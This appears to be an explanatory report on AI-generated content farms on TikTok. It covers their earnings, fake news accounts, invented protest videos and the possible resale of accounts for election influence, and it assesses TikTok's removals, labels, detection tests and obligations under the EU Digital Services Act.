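The Journal could not determine the operators' motives. Some may have wanted to make money and others to stir up conflict. Spam accounts often copy one another, so it was also hard to tell a single network from unrelated imitators. TikTok told the newspaper it had not determined whether the accounts linked to China belonged to a state-backed operation.

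There is only weak reason to infer that the program paid the operators. None of the four countries was on TikTok's list of eligible countries in July 2024, so the operators would have had to register their accounts elsewhere to get paid.

By 2025, some operators were posing as real news organizations. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* describes accounts that imitated CNN, Telemundo, Televisa and other outlets, usually with little more than a copied logo and a handle such as "breaking_us". Indicator reported that the accounts had 5.5 million followers in total and that their videos, which included fake immigration arrests and AI slop about world affairs, had received more than 200 million views by October 2025.

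The accounts kept spreading falsehoods until Indicator reported them to TikTok. After Indicator's earlier stories that year about fake newscasts and hoaxes, TikTok had removed many of the accounts and videos for breaking its rules on AI-generated content and harmful misinformation.

Indicator suggested that a familiar logo makes people pause for the three seconds needed for a "potentially monetizable view". That is too short for the Creator Rewards Program, where TikTok only counts views of at least five seconds. The word "potentially" also shows that Indicator was inferring income rather than documenting it.

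TikTok confirmed to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that three accounts behind racist AI videos had made sales. Those sales came through TikTok Shop, not the rewards program. TikTok removed 23 of the videos after the Bureau contacted it.

Videos of invented protests were still spreading in September 2026, when Euronews' *Gefälschte Massenproteste* (2026) reported a new wave in Europe. Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok* reported that several of the German videos contained messages favorable to the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Such messages could come from supporters of the party or from someone who noticed that they attract followers. Southern's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) reported that in July 2026 TikTok announced a test of ways to detect accounts that post AI spam about politics.

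### Could someone buy an audience to influence an election?

Maldita.es argues that accounts grown with political videos are dangerous even if their owners care only about money, because they provide an "existing infrastructure" for interference. An account that posts about a single cause attracts supporters of that cause, and the owner can then sell the account and its audience to anyone. A foreign government could buy a set of these accounts shortly before an election instead of spending months building its own.

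Mantzarlis also warned that buyers could use the accounts on sale in the WhatsApp group for influence operations or scams. In Indicator's *Anatomy of a TikTok scam*, Assaf Kipnis, who used to work on threat intelligence at Google and Meta, gave a similar warning about accounts that promoted a deceptive marketing scheme. He thought the owners could rent out the accounts as well as sell them.

The prices make the idea plausible. Even at the top price in Mantzarlis' sample, a hundred accounts would cost $23,500, a small sum for a government or a well-funded campaign.

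It is less clear how useful the audiences would be. The account that supported both candidates in Chile presumably attracted people from both sides, so a buyer could not treat its followers as one political group. The argument applies better to accounts that stick to one cause. Followers also matter less in the For You feed than on networks that mainly show posts from accounts people follow. They may also lose interest when an account changes its subject, as may have happened to the two supplement sellers in the AI Forensics study.

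Maldita.es found no case in which someone bought one of these accounts and used it to influence an election. Like Maldita.es, Mantzarlis and Kipnis described what buyers could do.

A possible example from Germany rests on weak evidence. *Inside Germany the AfDs army of staunch supporters in Nigeria* (2026), an article that circulates on a mirror site without a clear original publisher, describes research by the group Reset Tech on accounts that supported the AfD. It reports that 57 percent of the posts analyzed came from Nigeria. It also says that earlier investigations suggested the party had used fake accounts before the 2025 federal election. But the location of the posts can't show that anyone bought the accounts for political use, since a Nigerian operator could post about the AfD to gain followers, just as others posted about Iran.

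A campaign in Moldova looks much more like deliberate political work, because its accounts kept to one political line, unlike those that moved between babies, tarot and whichever protest was in the news. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a network whose earlier posts had consistently favored closer ties with Russia and opposed the European Union and Moldova's governing party. Some of its AI-generated images contrasted an idealized Soviet past with a bleak picture of Moldova today as it moves closer to the European Union.

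Videos made for money can also mislead voters even if the account is never sold. Maldita.es found that larger accounts, some of them verified, reposted videos of the invented protests as real events. Other people translated the videos and shared them on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. TikTok's AI-generated content label may warn people who see the original, but it disappears when someone uploads a copy elsewhere.

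## How TikTok limits reach and earnings, and how well it works

TikTok can remove an AI video, keep it out of the For You feed, refuse to pay for it, or only label it. These measures have very different effects on an operator's income.

| Measure | What it applies to | Effect on reach | Effect on program income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A video | Ends it | No new qualified views |
| Ban | An account | Ends it for every video | No further rewards |
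| Exclusion from the For You feed | A video, or an account for a time | People must find the video some other way | No new qualified views |
| Disqualification | A video's eligibility for payment | None by itself | No reward for that video |
| AI-generated content label | A video | None by itself, according to TikTok | No known direct effect |
| "See less AI" setting | One viewer's feed | Fewer views from that viewer | Fewer chances to earn |

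### Removing videos and accounts

TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.7 percent of those published, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the second quarter of 2026 it removed about 188.3 million, or 0.4 percent of the 42.2 billion published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). These figures imply that uploads grew from roughly 30 billion to 42 billion a quarter in less than a year, while removals fell slightly.

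TikTok emphasizes how quickly it removes videos. It took down 99.5 percent of the removed videos before any user reported them, and 92.7 percent within 24 hours. The other 7.3 percent, almost 14 million videos, stayed up for more than a day. A video can get many views without anyone reporting it. In the last quarter of 2025, the number of videos TikTok removed before anyone viewed them fell, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

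Only a small part of this enforcement seems to concern AI. In Kenya, TikTok removed nearly 11,000 videos under its policy on edited and AI-generated media, about 1.5 percent of its removals there. That policy targets deceptive or harmful material, so it would not apply to a farm that posts harmless videos of talking cats.

TikTok's spam policy fits content farms better. Stanusch and colleagues note that TikTok's signs of spam include using automation to run many accounts and posting large amounts of irrelevant material, which is close to their description of agentic AI accounts. Yet by 13 November 2025, only 68 of the 383 accounts they found, or about 18 percent, were inaccessible.

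The researchers could not confirm why 18 percent of the accounts had disappeared by 6 October. TikTok probably banned some of them, but operators may have deleted or renamed others. One missing account, which had posted AI videos of explosions and disasters, seemed to be back under a new username within about a week. TikTok had therefore banned at most 18 percent of the accounts by 6 October, although it may also have removed individual videos from accounts that survived.

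Some bans came late. The fake-news account that advertised Yapper had more than 85 million views on 1,333 videos by mid-September 2025, and became inaccessible on 17 October. The researchers assume that TikTok deleted it. Its operator also ran a second and a third account. According to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*, TikTok says it can ban any new account that a banned user tries to create. To do that, it first has to recognize that the new account belongs to the same person.

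TikTok pays monthly, so an account in the rewards program that lasts half a year could collect several payouts before a ban. There is no evidence that this account was in the program.

### Feed exclusion and disqualification

TikTok can stop recommending an account without banning it. Accounts that repeatedly break the For You feed's standards may become temporarily ineligible for recommendation, according to Techmgzn's *tiktok update promotes safer content creation and sharing*. For a farm that depends on the rewards program, this is nearly as bad as a ban while it lasts, since only views from the feed count toward its rewards. Outsiders can rarely tell when TikTok has done this, because the account looks much like one that viewers have grown tired of.

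Disqualification from payment is even harder to study because the video stays online with its view count intact, and only the creator sees the decision. TikTok publishes figures on payment enforcement for livestreams. allAfrica reported that in the second quarter of 2026, TikTok acted against 47.2 million livestreams and 26.8 million of their creators for breaking its monetization rules, with measures that included warnings and loss of income. TikTok does not appear to publish a similar count for the Creator Rewards Program, so nobody outside the company knows how many AI videos it has refused to pay for.

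Some creators say TikTok makes the opposite mistake and disqualifies original work. The main evidence is a collection of complaints, gathered by TechIssuesToday, about viral videos losing eligibility shortly before payment. The complaints show that creators have lost money they expected, but they are weak evidence of how often TikTok is wrong. People whose videos pass review have no reason to post about it, and readers usually get the creator's side without the reviewer's reasons. A creator may also consider a split-screen video original even though the program excludes that format.

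Still, some of the complaints are very likely justified. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos after successful appeals, equal to about 3 percent of the videos it removed in that period. Those cases concerned removal, not payment, but they show that TikTok's review process makes many errors.

AI copies make originality harder to judge. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) describes NPR's reporting on AI personas that use an invented face and voice to repeat a real creator's words, down to the pauses and "ums". One conspiracy video had nearly 20 million views, and its unlabeled AI copy got another 200,000. A system that looks for reused footage or sound would probably miss such a copy, because its footage and sound are new.

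Stricter review would hurt some creators more than content farms, because a wrongful rejection costs a week's income to a creator who spent the week on one video, but little to a farm that makes a hundred cheap ones. If TikTok tightens its originality checks without making them more accurate, it could drive away some of the people it wants to protect.

### What labels do

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos. It also adds labels itself, using its own detection models and Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching information about a file's origin, including whether it was made with AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard. In *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), TikTok announced that it would use the credentials to label AI videos uploaded from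 certain other platforms. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

TikTok acknowledges that Content Credentials can disappear when someone edits a video or uploads it again. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), the company therefore announced invisible watermarks that only it can read. It planned to add them to videos made with its own AI tools and to videos uploaded with Content Credentials. The watermarks should help TikTok recognize reuploaded copies of these videos. TikTok still has to rely on its detection models to catch AI-generated videos made elsewhere and uploaded without credentials.

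A label does not by itself reduce a video's reach. Gear Briefly (2026) reported that, according to TikTok's support page, turning on the creator label does not affect distribution as long as the video follows the Community Guidelines. Stanusch and colleagues likewise found no relevant correlation between labels and reach. Some operators may suspect that labels do reduce reach, since the researchers saw AI hashtags disappear from videos for a day and then return.

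TikTok's statement covers distribution, not payment, but no known TikTok page says that a label lowers a creator's pay. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. On either platform, a label could still reduce income indirectly if viewers who notice it stop watching sooner.

Many AI videos have no label. Stanusch and colleagues checked about 25,000 posts and found that 55 percent had neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption. Creators had disclosed AI use in 42 percent, and TikTok had added its own label to 1.38 percent.

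Neither the 55 percent nor the 1.38 percent directly measures failure. TikTok requires labels only for realistic material, so an unlabeled cartoon of a dancing vegetable may break no rule. TikTok also has little need to label a video its creator has already labeled. A fairer measure is how many of the roughly 14,600 posts whose creators had disclosed nothing were labeled by TikTok. It labeled 347, or 2.4 percent. Even if half of the 14,600 were too unrealistic to need a label, TikTok would have labeled only about one in twenty of the rest.

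Hidden data in another 293 posts suggested that TikTok's system had checked the video and wrongly classified it as not AI-generated. The researchers estimate that the system is 95 percent accurate, but that figure cannot be the share of AI videos it detects, because most of the undisclosed ones had no label.

Only 38 operators labeled everything they posted, 112 labeled nothing, and 229 labeled some posts but not others. This looks more like indifference to a rule TikTok rarely enforces than a plan to deceive. Among accounts that mentioned AI in their captions, 85 percent mentioned it near the beginning, where viewers could see it.

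### Letting viewers choose less AI

In November 2025, TikTok announced that it would test a setting for AI-generated content in Manage Topics, a menu where people can already ask for more or less of subjects such as dance or sports. Viewers can use the setting to see less AI content, but not to block it completely. TikTok described it as a way to tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely".

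The rollout has been slow. TikTok (2026) still called the setting a test in March, as the company did in its July announcement. TikTok does not seem to have published how many people use the setting or how much AI content it filters out.

Stanusch and colleagues welcomed the setting but doubted it would work well, because TikTok can only show people less of what it recognizes as AI. They also wanted an option to block AI content completely.

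The setting might discourage honest labeling. If TikTok uses labels to decide which videos to show less often, operators who label their videos lose some viewers they would have kept by hiding the AI. TikTok could avoid this by relying on its own detection, but only if that detection has improved much since 2025.

### The July 2026 test

TikTok announced its most direct measure against AI content farms on 10 July 2026, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva according to ITWeb's *TikTok tests AI-generated spam detection in SA* (2026). ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* reports that TikTok said it would test better detection in the coming weeks of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam on topics that could endanger public trust or well-being. TikTok named politics and current events, financial advice, and medical content.

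This would cover the invented protests that Maldita.es found, and probably the health accounts that turned to selling supplements. Accounts that post animals, toddlers or sexualized women appear to fall outside it, although they made up much of the AI Forensics sample.

The test looks at whole accounts, which makes sense because a single AI video about a protest might be satire, while two hundred similar ones from the same account are much easier to recognize as spam. But Southern observed that TikTok did not define which accounts qualify or say what happens after it detects one. TikTok could ban the account, stop recommending it or remove it from the rewards program.

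No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest enforcement figures cover April to June, before the test began.

One of the two large numbers in TikTok's announcement was the more than 86 million fake accounts it had removed in the first three months of 2026. Fake accounts differ from AI spam accounts. Many fake accounts exist to inflate other people's likes and followers and may never post a video, while a content farm can be a single account with a real owner and a real audience. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, adds that people run some fake accounts by hand, so not all of them are bots.

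Antipov mainly objects that a count of removed accounts doesn't show how many people saw their posts before the removal. He cites a network in Kazakhstan whose six accounts had almost 493,000 followers. Its operators used pages that were already popular to post criticism of American foreign policy. Removing those six accounts would barely change the count but would matter more than removing thousands of accounts that nobody follows.

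The 86 million was also a decline. TikTok removed 118.6 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and either 147.7 million or 143.8 million in the fourth (Business Cafe and ITWeb give different figures). People may have created fewer fake accounts, or TikTok may have blocked more of them at sign-up or missed more. The global count may also have stopped including the United States, where a separate company took over TikTok's operations in January 2026 and now publishes its own figures.

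TikTok US removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter and stopped 64.8 million spam accounts from being created, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*. It also removed 781.4 million fake followers, which may affect payouts more than the other measures because operators who bought followers to reach the 10,000 minimum can lose them. AI Forensics may have seen this happen in 2025, when 19 of the accounts it monitored each lost more than 100 followers in a month.

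The other number was 3 billion videos labeled as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion in November 2025. TikTok and its creators had labeled about 1.7 billion more in under eight months. Judging by the quarterly figures, users probably published around 100 billion videos in that time, so the new labels would cover roughly 2 percent of them. Nobody can say whether that is a good result without knowing how many of the 100 billion needed a label. Stanusch and colleagues made the same criticism of TikTok's European figures and asked the company to publish the percentage of AI content that gets labeled, broken down by topic.

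### What a new account sees

The best-known measurement of AI slop on TikTok is Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026 with data from May. Kapwing's staff opened one new account, scrolled through the first 500 videos in its For You feed and counted 294 (59 percent) as AI slop.

Kapwing also reviewed 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories, but the percentage does not come from these videos. Among them, the share of slop was 57.4 percent in the children's category, about a third in science and education, health, and history, and under 2 percent in fitness, music and fashion. Of the 100 videos Kapwing checked under #cartoonkids, 97 were slop.

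Kapwing describes slop as "careless, low-quality content" made to farm views or sway political opinion, but its count included any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. Including carefully made AI animations would make the result too high, while missing convincing fakes would make it too low.

A single account also provides little evidence about new users in general. TikTok chooses a new user's first videos partly by location and language, then adapts to what the person watches, so another account might have had a much lower or higher share. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* points out that Kapwing sells video creation tools and has a commercial interest in the contrast between human-made and AI-generated content.

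Even so, Kapwing's count of 294 out of 500 is too high to be chance. It suggests that in May 2026, TikTok's measures were not keeping obvious AI videos out of at least some new users' feeds. Kapwing did not report using the "see less AI" setting, so the count doesn't test that setting. The count also predates the July test.

### How YouTube's rule compares

YouTube updated its policy on repetitive and inauthentic videos in July 2025, and Southern reported that Meta soon followed with measures against unoriginal content. YouTube's written rule on templated AI videos is more explicit than TikTok's, so creators have a better idea of what to avoid, but reviewers still have to decide when a template becomes too generic.

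In Kapwing's test of YouTube Shorts, 104 of the first 500 videos (21 percent) were AI slop. YouTube's clearer rule might partly explain the difference from TikTok, but the test can't show that because it compares one account on each platform, and the platforms also differ in their recommendation algorithms and in what their users upload. Search Engine Journal notes that nobody has measured whether either company's efforts changed what new users see.

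### Do the payouts break European law?

Maldita.es argues that TikTok breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, by paying for videos such as those of invented protests. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. A program that rewards people for inventing protests arguably increases one of those risks.

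Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok named AI-generated content as a factor that can make other risks worse in its 2024 risk assessment under the Act, so it would find it hard to say that it had not foreseen the problem.

The argument is weaker on payment because Maldita.es had no payment records. But the hope of being paid can attract operators even if TikTok rejects most of their videos, so the missing records may matter less than they seem to. TikTok could answer that the Act requires only reasonable measures, and point to its originality rule, labels and removals. A regulator would then have to decide whether those measures work, and the published figures aren't enough to settle that.

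Stanusch and colleagues also see the lack of reliable watermarks and labels as a shortcoming under Article 35(1)(k) of the Act, which lists clear marking of realistic AI-generated content among the measures platforms can take against such risks. Their labeling data support this claim more directly than any data support the claim about payouts, although some of the unlabeled posts are plainly unrealistic.

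Neither TikTok nor the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, appears to have publicly answered Maldita.es' argument. The Commission can demand internal information from TikTok, so it could find out which of the 550 accounts were in the program and what they earned.
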